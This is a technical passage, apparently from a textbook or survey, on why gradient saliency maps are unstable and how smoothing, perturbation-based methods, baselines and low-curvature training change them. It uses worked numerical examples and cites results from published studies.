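For the quarter circle, d is 0.157, so the limit is 1.57, and the actual change is 1.41. If the surface doubles back on itself, two inputs can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Nearly identical images can then have very different gradients even if no part of the surface bends sharply.

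The curvature of the surface in a given direction equals the score's second derivative in that direction divided by the length of the gradient. Surfaces therefore tend to bend most sharply where the score is nearly flat. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the ratio of curvature to slope at ImageNet photographs, which is an upper limit on the surface's curvature at each photograph. The ratio averaged about 10,000 with ordinary training, so moving an image by 0.0001 could turn its gradient by 57 degrees.

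### Smoothing with softplus

In a ReLU network the surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the edges by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}).

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Softplus is almost the same as a ReLU when β is large, and it bends gently when β is small. They proved that κ is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights, provided the gradient's length stays above some minimum.

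The proposed remedy, β-smoothing, replaces ReLU with softplus (β around 1) only when computing the explanation, and keeps the ReLU network for classification. In the small ReLU network, the true gradients on either side of the crease are (4, −5) and (6, −3). Smoothing with β = 1 changes them to (4.29, −3.65) and (4.28, −3.63).

On manipulated photographs, lowering the softplus parameter β restored a map similar to the original. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 backward passes, whereas β-smoothing needs one. For a network with a single layer, the softplus gradient provably equals the average of the ReLU gradient over inputs with a certain bell-shaped noise, whose width is proportional to 1/β. β-smoothing therefore replaces the infinitesimal limit with an average over a neighbourhood whose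 size is set by β.

The smoothed gradient is the exact gradient of a different network. At (1.99, 2), the true score rises by 0.006 when x₁ rises by 0.001, while the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.0043. Smoothing therefore makes the explanation more stable but less accurate for very small changes.

### Retraining the classifier

Two training runs can produce classifiers that are equally accurate but have different gradients, as the example of the two temperature sensors showed. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how much retraining changes saliency maps for chest X-rays. They trained the same network, InceptionV3, twice to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and twice to detect pneumonia. Then they compared the maps from each pair using the structural similarity index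 (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common.

| Maps compared | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to locate the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |
| XRAI (most repeatable saliency method) | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Plain gradient | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad (least repeatable) | 0.176 | 0.270 |

The networks in the first row learned what to mark from outlines or boxes that doctors had drawn, whereas a classifier's training doesn't constrain its gradient in that way. SSIM also treats two blank areas as identical, which favours any method that leaves most of the image blank. But the low values for the gradient still matter to a hospital that updates its software, because a doctor might then see a different map for the same X-ray and the same diagnosis.

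SmoothGrad was the least repeatable method here, although it was the most stable in the tests of Agarwal and colleagues. Averaging over noisy inputs removes only the differences between neighbouring inputs of one model, so differences between two models remain. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) measured similarity by rank correlation and also found that SmoothGrad, along with a smoothed form of integrated gradients, gave the least similar maps when the two classifiers had different architectures.

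Arun and colleagues acknowledged that two models need not have the same explanation. If two networks rely on different parts of the X-ray, their maps should differ. Low repeatability shows that a map describes one trained network and is poor evidence about the disease.

### Altering the model instead of the input

Someone who controls the training can also change the explanations on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three ImageNet networks with an added penalty that pushed their explanation maps towards a chosen pattern, such as the frame of the picture. They mainly penalised LRP and Grad-CAM maps, but other kinds of map often changed too. In ResNet-50, a penalty on LRP also moved gradient maps taken at a late layer to the frame in 81 per cent of 10,000 photographs, while a penalty on Grad-CAM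 moved none of them. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1 per cent to 73.0 with the LRP penalty and 74.2 with the Grad-CAM penalty.

A deletion test checked whether a manipulated network had begun to rely on different pixels. Removing the pixels marked as important in the original map harmed the original and manipulated networks almost equally. Removing those marked in the new map did less harm than removing pixels at random. The manipulated network was still using the same parts of the image, even though its new Grad-CAM map highlighted others.

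Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that such manipulation need not cost any accuracy. Their example is a bank whose logit for granting a loan is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient (0.9, 0.1) exposes the discrimination. Now the bank adds the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 × income, and changes the logit to

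0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax).

The last bracket is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look irrelevant.

The general theorem assumes that real inputs, like these applicants, lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. The classifier's outputs on real data determine its slopes along the surface but not at right angles to it. So for any target map, a second classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all real data and has a gradient that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If small photographs of 3,072 numbers varied in only 50 independent ways, this bound would be 0.016.

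Anders and colleagues trained networks on small images so that the explanation maps showed the number 42. The maps matched the target image with an SSIM of about 0.8, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

As a remedy, they also proposed discarding the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. In the loan example, the honest and the manipulated gradients both become (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and the discrimination is visible again. The surface is hard to find, however. For CIFAR-10, they had to train another network to estimate it, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

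The manipulated gradient correctly describes the classifier. If an applicant's tax rose while their income stayed the same, the new logit would fall steeply. But no such applicants exist, so the gradient misleads anyone who reads it as an account of how the bank treats real applicants.

### Stable maps that ignore the model

A map that marks the centre of every photograph would pass every stability test so far, but it would explain nothing about the classifier. A less obvious example is an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector's output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, even though it doesn't use a classifier.

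"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests in which the explanation *should* change. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, recomputing the maps at each stage. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a relative of DeconvNet, did not, even when no learned weights were left. The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The gradients of these networks also differed substantially from those of properly trained ones.

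Gradient × input showed that visual inspection is unreliable in this test. After the weights in several layers were randomized, its map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies the gradient by the photograph. But the signs in the map had lost almost all correlation with those in the original map as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The gradient of a linear score w·x is w, so it changes whenever w does. A map of random noise computed from the weights would also pass. Some features of a gradient map do not come from training. Adebayo and colleagues found that, in a network with one convolutional layer, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but different at an edge,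 so edges stand out even when the weights are random.

The results also depend on what counts as passing the test. Arun and colleagues passed a method only if its map from a fully randomised network was less similar to the original map than the maps of two different X-rays are to each other. On the collapsed-lung data, guided backpropagation passed and the plain gradient failed. This rule may put methods with grainy maps at a disadvantage, because their maps of different X-rays already have little in common. XRAI, the most repeatable method, failed for both diseases, so it may be repeatable partly because it is insensitive to the model.

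*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the sanity checks on these images. When an image contains a single object, a map that follows the object's edges looks much the same for any network, so which methods fail can depend on the choice of images.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. All scores stayed the same, so an explanation should stay the same too. In the small ReLU network, subtracting 3 from the first feature and 2 from the second changes the input (3, 2) to (0, 0), and adjusting the biases changes the units to max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 4) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1). The score is still 10 and the gradient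 is still (4, −5), but gradient × input changes from (12, −10) to (0, 0).

One experiment shifted the brightness of handwritten digits from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. The plain gradient was identical for both versions, as follows from the algebra. Integrated gradients also stayed the same when the reference was a black image, but not when it was a list of zeros. The plain gradient's stability under this shift is an advantage, but a limited one, because its entries still depend on the units of measurement.

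### When an explanation should change

Ghorbani and colleagues believe that the maps before and after their attacks differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the gradient is wrong. The gradient measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, and it does so correctly in both cases.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly argued that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies, so they divide the change in the explanation by the change inside the model or in its output. But a model can behave differently at two inputs that give the same output. The score x₁x₂ is 2 at both (1, 2) and (2, 1), and its gradients there are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both gradients are correct, since raising the first feature by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score at (1, 2) and 0.1 at (2, 1). Relative output stability would still be extremely poor, because the output doesn't change and the denominator is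 therefore only the small minimum set to avoid dividing by zero.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a classifier needs to see every influence on the score, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the underlying subject, such as a disease, needs the influences that persist from one input to the next. For that purpose, an explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

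This defence justifies using the gradient to describe tiny changes, but not to predict the effect of larger ones. When the gradients at two neighbouring inputs differ greatly, at least one of them is accurate only over a short distance. An analyst can find out which by changing the pixels that each map highlights, first by one brightness step and then by ten, and comparing the actual change in the score with the predicted one.

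## Replacing the point with a neighbourhood of chosen size

An analyst who knows what size of change matters can fix that size before computing the explanation, instead of computing a gradient and then measuring how far it holds. Several popular methods work this way, although their inventors described them in different terms. Han and colleagues showed that eight methods, including the plain gradient, follow the same procedure.

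### One recipe for eight methods

The analyst chooses a rule for generating changed versions of the input x, finds the linear model closest to the classifier on those versions, and presents the linear model's weights w as the explanation. "Closest" can refer to the scores, as in an ordinary least-squares fit, or to the slopes, in which case the fit minimises the average of ‖∇f − w‖².

| Method | Changed versions of x | What the fit matches |
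|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus noise of width σ, with σ tending to 0 | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise of width σ | slopes |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise of width σ | scores |
| Gradient × input | tx, with t between a and 1, and a tending to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | tx, with t between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | x with one feature off | scores |
| LIME | x with random sets of features off, mostly those closest to x | scores |
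| KernelSHAP | the same, with weights from game theory | scores |

A linear model has the same slope w everywhere. When the fit matches w to the gradients of f at noisy inputs around x, the w with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As σ shrinks, the noisy inputs move closer to x, and the mean tends to ∇f(x) if the gradient is continuous there.

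Integrated gradients multiplies the input by a factor t between 0 and 1 instead of adding noise. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a feature's own factor is the feature's value times its gradient entry. Averaging over t gives the explanation, which is x times the mean gradient along the path from 0 to x. If t runs only from a to 1, the path shrinks to the input as a tends to 1, and the explanation tends to gradient × input.

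DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and LRP do not fit the recipe because they alter the backward pass, so their results are not slopes of the classifier. Maps of absolute values do not fit it either. Their weights are never negative, so they cannot reproduce even a linear classifier that has a negative weight.

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation is accurate over every neighbourhood, unless the classifier is as simple as the model that explains it. Let L(g, x) be the error of a linear model g at an input x, and let d be the worst error of the best possible linear model:

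d = min over g of [max over x of L(g, x)].

Take any explanation g\* of an input x₀, however accurate it is nearby, and let x̂ be the input where its error is largest. Then

L(g\*, x̂) = max over x of L(g\*, x) ≥ d,

because no model's worst error can be smaller than the best model's worst error. The straight line from x₀ to x̂ is a neighbourhood that contains x̂, so g\* has an error of at least d somewhere in it.

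For the score x² on inputs between −1 and 1, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1, so d = 0.5. The gradient at 0 gives the constant 0, which is accurate to 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of 0 but wrong by 1 at −1 and 1.

The theorem bounds only the largest error in the bad neighbourhood, not the average, and that neighbourhood can extend as far as the worst input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the gradient is inaccurate over the changes a particular user cares about. It does show that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone has specified a neighbourhood.

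An experiment with a small neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy illustrates this. For 100 inputs, Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Deletion tests of saliency maps make the first kind of change, so they put the plain gradient at a disadvantage.

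The framework also helps explain why methods disagree so often. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods fitted to different changes to the input can disagree in this way even if each is accurate for the changes it was fitted to.

### Averaging the gradient over noise

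SmoothGrad draws n noisy copies of the input, computes the gradient at each, and takes the mean:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + ξᵢ), with each ξᵢ drawn from a Gaussian of width σ.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this sample mean from the expected value that it estimates. For a continuous score of the kind neural networks compute, the expected value is the exact gradient of a smoothed score,

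F(x) = E[f(x + ξ)],

since the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. The hypercube average that Baehrens and colleagues suggested does the same with a box in place of the Gaussian, and softplus smoothing approximates it inside the network.

The rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) shows the effect. Gaussian noise leaves the x alone on average but multiplies the ripple by exp(−(100σ)²/2). The averaged slope at 0 is therefore

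1 + 10·exp(−(100σ)²/2).

| Noise width σ | Average slope | Average absolute slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 7.73 |
| 0.02 | 2.35 | 6.57 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 6.40 |

At σ = 0.05, the ripple has vanished from the average slope, leaving only the trend. For a step of 0.5, the true rise is 0.474; the smoothed slope predicts 0.5 and the plain gradient predicts 5.5. For a step of 0.001, the true rise is 0.01098; the plain gradient's prediction of 0.0110 is accurate, while the smoothed slope's prediction is too small by a factor of 11.

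The last column behaves differently because taking absolute values before averaging stops the ups and downs from cancelling. The result measures the score's total movement, up and down, per unit of x. It is not the slope of the smoothed score, and no amount of noise will bring it down to 1. Many published maps average absolute or squared gradients, so they show only where the score changes rapidly.

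With Gaussian noise, the average slope equals the slope of the best straight line through the scores, which is why C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree in expectation. The proof uses integration by parts, which requires a continuous score. The decision tree for loan applicants does not meet this requirement, because its score jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 at an income of 30,000. For an applicant who earns 29,000, SmoothGrad returns zero for any σ, because every slope it averages is zero. With σ = 1,000, C-LIME fits a line to the scores and gives a slope of about 0.12 per 1,000 of income. An analyst who wants to explain a tree over a neighbourhood should therefore fit the scores rather than average the gradients.

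The best straight line over a neighbourhood can still fit the score badly. For the score x² at 0, the average slope is 0 for every σ, although any step away from 0 raises the score. Averaging over a neighbourhood smooths out ripples smaller than it, but doesn't remove the curvature across it.

### How much noise, and how many samples

Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest input values, and found that maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. They judged both by eye. Their settings are still in use. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 10 per cent noise and 50 samples to reduce the noise in their heatmaps.

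The amount of noise can change which feature seems to matter most. For the score x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂) at the origin, the averaged gradient is (1, 6.07) at σ = 0.01, (1, 1.35) at 0.02 and (1, 0.00) at 0.05. The second feature has the larger component until σ reaches about 0.021, and the first does after that.

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain such reversals with the Fourier analysis they applied to plain gradient maps. Averaging over noise suppresses the high frequencies that differentiation amplifies. Differentiating a wave of frequency k and taking the signed average scales its amplitude by k·exp(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ. Each σ therefore emphasises a different band of frequencies, and a user who tries several values may choose the map that matches their expectations.

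They prefer to average squared gradients, and apply the same reasoning to these averages. The rippled line is a counterexample to that step. Its average squared slope at 0 falls from 121 without noise to 51 at σ = 0.05, then stays at 51 as σ increases further, so adding noise never filters out the ripple.

Instead of choosing σ by eye, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose picking the σ whose band best matches the frequencies in the classifier, or averaging the maps over all σ from 0 to 1. In their deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better, the usual rule of thumb scored 0.157, the matched σ 0.187 and the average over σ 0.169. Both proposals make the result reproducible, but neither depends on the change the user has in mind. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that "optimal" refers only to the information extracted, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

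If the explanation is meant to predict scores, σ should match the size of the changes being asked about. Someone who wants to know the effect of income changes of around 1,000 should use noise of about that width. The analyst can then check the fit on noisy copies that weren't used for fitting. Han and colleagues recommend splitting the perturbed inputs into training, validation and test sets to allow this check, and knew of no LIME software that did so.

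For images, the neighbourhood is much larger than σ suggests. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to 150,000 pixel values moves an image a distance of about 0.1 × √150,000 ≈ 39, and almost no sample lands much closer. Changing every value by one brightness step in 255 moves it only about 1.5. SmoothGrad at its usual settings therefore describes how the network responds around heavily speckled copies of a photograph, not around copies that look the same.

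Fifty samples may be enough to draw a gradient map, but they are too few to estimate a single slope accurately. For the rippled line at σ = 0.05, the slopes at the noisy inputs have a standard deviation of 7.07, so the mean of 50 of them has a standard error of 7.07/√50 = 1.0, as large as the slope it estimates. Errors of this size may go unnoticed in a map because the viewer's eye averages over many pixels. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 samples.

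### Objections to the noise

Gaussian noise can push input values outside their valid range. A black pixel already has the lowest possible brightness, so half of all noise values push it below zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that the probability of a noisy value leaving the valid range can be as high as 12.6 per cent. It argues that these out-of-range inputs add noise to the map.

Even samples within the range don't look like photographs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, found that noisy copies of ordinary images produced activations near the end of a ResNet-50 that did not align with those of the originals. When they trained the network further on images with random noise and altered brightness, the SmoothGrad maps got visibly worse, which they attribute to the network having learned to ignore the noise. But the retrained network computes a different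 function, so its map should change, and a worse-looking map may still predict the smoothed score correctly.

Luo and colleagues propose instead blacking out a random 70 per cent of the pixels in each sample, since the rest are usually enough to recognise the object. This did best on every network they tried, but they scored each map by its statistical dependence on the image. That measure is questionable because a copy of the image would score perfectly without using the classifier. In their derivation they also assume that pixels are independent of one another, even though they justify blacking pixels out on the grounds that pixels are redundant.

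A 2026 objection to averaging gradient maps is that when their peaks lie in different places, the average is a broad smear with no clear peak. Essafouri and colleagues measured how far noise shifted the bright parts of the map in the weather-forecasting network. Noise that worsened the forecast by less than 1 per cent moved the centre of the map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. In forecasts five hours ahead, where the network runs on its own output, the centre moved by about 115 kilometres.

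Their remedy, WassersteinGrad, looks for the map that needs the least total movement of brightness to turn into each of the noisy maps. It was far more stable than SmoothGrad, by a factor of about 21 on one measure for one-hour forecasts. In a deletion test of the five-hour forecasts, it scored 0.762 against SmoothGrad's 0.757, a difference well within the statistical error. It discards the signs before combining the maps, so it is better suited to locating an influence than to predicting a change. The smear is the correct gradient of the smoothed forecast and is misleading only if read as the location of a single cause.

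### Integrated gradients and its baseline

Integrated gradients describes one definite change, from the input x to a baseline x′ that the analyst chooses, often an image of zeros. The contribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (the mean of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) exactly, whatever the curvature in between.

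In the small ReLU network, the gradient along the straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 2) is (6, −3) for the first 80 per cent of the way, where only one hidden unit is active, and (4, −5) for the rest. The mean is (5.6, −3.4), and multiplying by the input gives contributions of 16.8 and −6.8. They add up to 10, which is the score at (3, 2) minus the score of 0 at the baseline. Gradient × input uses only the gradient from the last part of the path, and its contributions add up to 2.

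The total is exact only when both features go to zero together. If x₁ alone goes to zero, the score falls by 10, not 16.8, so the individual contributions don't predict the effects of individual changes.

A contribution can also have the opposite sign from the gradient. The score x(1 − x) has a slope of −0.6 at x = 0.8, so a small increase in x lowers the score. But the score is 0.16 there and 0 at x = 0, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives a contribution of +0.16. Both signs are correct, because the gradient describes a small change around x = 0.8 and the contribution describes the whole change from x = 0. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the sign can depend on how much of the path one includes, and warn against reading a negative sign as evidence against the class.

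The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of σ in SmoothGrad. With (3, 0) as the baseline in the small network, the contributions become 0 and −8. The first contribution is 0 because that feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, even though the score is very sensitive to it.

### Switching features on and off

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016, replaces continuous changes with switches. For a photograph it works as follows:

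1. Divide the image into segments, each of which can be on (unchanged) or off (painted over).
2. Switch random sets of segments off and run the classifier on each resulting image.
3. Give each result a weight that falls with its distance from the original, at a rate set by a kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the switches. Its weights are the explanation.

LIME thus describes how removing whole parts of the input, alone or in combination, affects the classifier's output. It needs no gradient, so it works for decision trees and for classifiers that return only labels.

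Twenty segments have 1,048,576 on/off combinations, but a linear model of them has only 21 adjustable numbers, so each method needs a weighting that determines which combinations the model fits best. Mittelstadt and colleagues compared different methods' weightings and concluded that none is better a priori. Occlusion uses only the combinations with one segment off. KernelSHAP weights the combinations so that the fitted numbers become Shapley values, which in game theory are a player's contribution averaged over the orders in which the players could join.

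For the small network at (3, 2), with "off" meaning 0, the score is 10 with both features on, 18 with only x₁ on, and 0 in the other two cases. The methods then give these contributions.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Change it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 12 | −10 | 2 | a tiny step towards (0, 0), scaled up to the full distance |
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | −6.8 | 10 | both features shrinking to 0 together |
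| Occlusion | 10 | −8 | 2 | one feature going to 0 while the other keeps its value |
| KernelSHAP | 14 | −4 | 10 | one feature going to 0, averaged over the other being on and off |

LIME's result depends on the kernel width. A very narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the case with both features off, so the result approaches occlusion's 10 and −8. A very wide kernel weights all four cases equally and gives 14 and −4. Scholbeck and colleagues also cite the kernel width's strong influence as a known source of unreliable LIME explanations.

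Switching a feature on and off does not show how the score changes in between. Han and colleagues give the example of a sine wave that is zero at both the input and the "off" value of zero. Both settings give the same score, so LIME assigns the feature no weight, although the score rises and falls between them. This is correct for removing the feature completely, but it would mislead someone planning a smaller change.

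### Finite steps with a measure of non-linearity

The forward difference, f(x + h) − f(x), is the most direct of these methods because it gives the exact change in the model's output for a chosen step h. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend it in place of the derivative, and their version allows several features to change at once, each by its own amount.

Since a difference hides the shape of the score along the way, they accompany it with a non-linearity measure. It compares the score with the straight line, or secant, that joins the two ends of the step. Let I be the squared gap between the score and the secant, integrated along the step, and let V be the squared gap between the score and its own mean. The measure works like the R² of a regression,

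1 − I/V,

so it is 1 if the score follows the secant exactly, and lower the more the score departs from it.

For the logistic function at x = 4, reducing x by 1 lowers the probability by 0.029, and the measure is 0.92. Reducing x by 4 lowers the probability by 0.482, and the measure is 0.49. The low value means the effect can't be divided in proportion to the step. Half the reduction, from 4 to 2, lowers the probability by 0.101, rather than the 0.241 that proportional division would give.

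The measure can be high even when the gradient at the start is a poor guide. On the rippled line, it is about 0.93 for a step from 0 to 1, because the score stays close to the secant throughout. But the gradient at 0 is 11, more than eleven times the secant's slope.

Scholbeck and colleagues also tested steps that leave the range of the training data. They trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on inputs between −5 and 5 whose correct output was roughly x², and computed the effect of raising x by 1. Above x = 4, where the step ended outside that range, the effects became irregular and no longer reflected the true relationship. They advise shortening the step until it ends within the range of the training data. The limit h → 0 avoids this problem almost entirely, which is one practical argument for the derivative.

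### "Compared to what?"

Each of these methods compares the input with something else, which somebody has to choose. Mittelstadt and colleagues objected to LIME and similar methods because asking what a feature contributes to a score leaves open "the contribution compared to what?" For a word count, the natural alternative is zero, a text without the word. A salary has no such alternative, because a loan classifier works only on applicants with valid salaries, and it is unclear which other salary to use.

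The income tree shows how much can depend on the choice. The applicant's income of 29,000 contributes exactly 0 to the score when compared with an income of 20,000, and exactly −0.5 when compared with 40,000.

The choice is harder to notice with photographs. A pixel cannot be absent, so the methods replace it with another value, such as a uniform colour or a blurred version of its surroundings. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if the replacement is grey, pixels that were already grey seem to have no effect. As with the baseline (3, 0) in the small network, there is no change to measure where the input equals the baseline. A blurred copy keeps the colours and removes only fine texture, so the explanation makes the classifier seem to rely on texture alone, even if it also uses colour.

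Sarpong and Commey list other baselines in use, including the average input and random training examples. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. But the choice of baseline isn't always arbitrary. An applicant who asks what would happen if they earned 2,000 more has specified both the alternative and the step, and the forward difference gives the exact answer. The difficulty arises when someone asks how much income contributed without saying what to compare it with.

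With the gradient, nobody has to choose an alternative salary, because it compares the applicant only with people who earn infinitesimally more or less. But this neighbourhood has no size, so the gradient at 29,000 is zero and does not reveal the threshold 1,000 higher.

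## Training a model whose gradients are stable

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood smooths the explanation without changing the classifier. A developer can instead train a classifier whose gradient changes more slowly as the input changes, and use that gradient as the explanation. The explanation is then still the exact derivative of the model in use, but it approximates the model's behaviour accurately over a larger distance from the input.

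### Adversarial training

Engineers developed adversarial training to defend against attacks. For each training image, the program searches for the change δ that raises the loss most while moving no pixel by more than ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. As in the one-step attack, the worst change under the Taylor model raises the loss by

ε Σᵢ |∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|.

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with this sum added to the loss. The gradients (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0) are almost equally long, but their sums are 1.0 and 0.7, so training favours the second, which is sparser.

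Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof uses a training objective that matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, deeper networks trained with a small ε were about as accurate as ordinary ones and had sparser gradients. Sparsity was measured mainly by the share of gradient entries below a threshold. A second measure, Hoyer sparsity, compares the sum of the entries' absolute values with the gradient's length. It did not increase when training limited the total length of the change instead of the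 change to each pixel.

A sparse gradient can still be unstable, as the max-pooling example showed. Adversarial training helps stabilize the gradient because a multi-step attack also finds nearby points where the loss rises faster than the slope at the image predicts. Training against these points therefore also discourages curvature. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that gradients predicted the log-probability well only after training against attacks of four or more steps.

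Adversarial training also changes which features the classifier uses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a constructed task. One feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of d other features is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3/√d in the direction of the label. With d = 10,000, that mean is 0.03 and the average of these features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who moves each of these features by 0.06 against the label changes the mean to −0.03, and the sign is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

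A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy on this data has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack. The averaging classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 features, while the robust one-feature classifier's gradient has a single non-zero entry. The robust classifier's explanation is simpler because it describes a different model, which is less accurate on ordinary inputs.

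### Penalties on the gradient and its curvature

The developer can add the squared length of the gradient to the loss instead of searching for attacks. This penalty also favors some models over others that fit the data equally well. When two temperature sensors always agree, the scores x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 are equally accurate, but the gradient of the average, (0.5, 0.5), has half the squared length of the other two. A small penalty should lead every training run to the average, so retraining would no longer change the explanation. Adversarial training discourages a large sum of absolute gradient values, but that sum is 1 for all three scores, so it doesn't favor any of them.

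Making a gradient smaller doesn't necessarily make it more stable. Dividing a score by ten makes its gradient and curvature ten times smaller, but the saliency map looks the same and changes just as much in relative terms. Some methods therefore penalise curvature directly. CURE, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, estimates curvature from the difference between gradients at nearby inputs. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) searches for a small change to the image that disrupts the saliency map, then penalises the resulting change in the map. Training with this penalty made plain gradient maps significantly more robust to such attacks.

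Poschl penalised the second and third derivatives on the two interlocking crescents with 30 per cent of the training labels wrong. The growth rate λ fell from 1.59 to 0.94, while the test error rose only from 32.25 to 32.47 per cent. By the rough conversion used earlier, the radius at a tolerance of 10 per cent almost doubled, from 0.041 to 0.078. On MNIST with 20 per cent wrong labels, accuracy was 89 per cent with a strong penalty on the first derivative alone and 95 per cent with an equally strong penalty on the second to fourth. This suggests that penalising the higher derivatives can reduce accuracy less than penalising the first, although Poschl did not test saliency maps.

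### Low-curvature networks

Penalties computed at the training images take a lot of computation and don't control the curvature elsewhere. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) limits curvature through the design of the layers. It measures curvature relative to the length of the gradient, C = ‖H‖/‖∇f‖, which doesn't change when the score is rescaled. Moving the input by a small δ changes the gradient by at most about C‖δ‖ times its length.

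For a chain of one-dimensional functions, each layer adds to C its own curvature-to-slope ratio, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. A similar bound holds for whole networks. It leaves three things to control:

1. The activation functions. The network uses softplus with its value at zero subtracted, (1/β) log[(1 + e^{βz})/2]. Its ratio is at most β, and it approaches the straight line z/2 as β shrinks. The network learns β, and the training penalises large values.
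2. The weights. Each weight matrix is divided by the most it can stretch any vector, so that it never magnifies a change.
3. Batch normalisation. The network learns a limit on how much each of these layers can magnify a change, and the training penalises high limits.

Neither penalty requires second derivatives or extra searches. Srinivas and colleagues compared the design with other methods on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 and the loss as the function f.

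| Training | Average C | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 116 | 76.5% | 500 |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |

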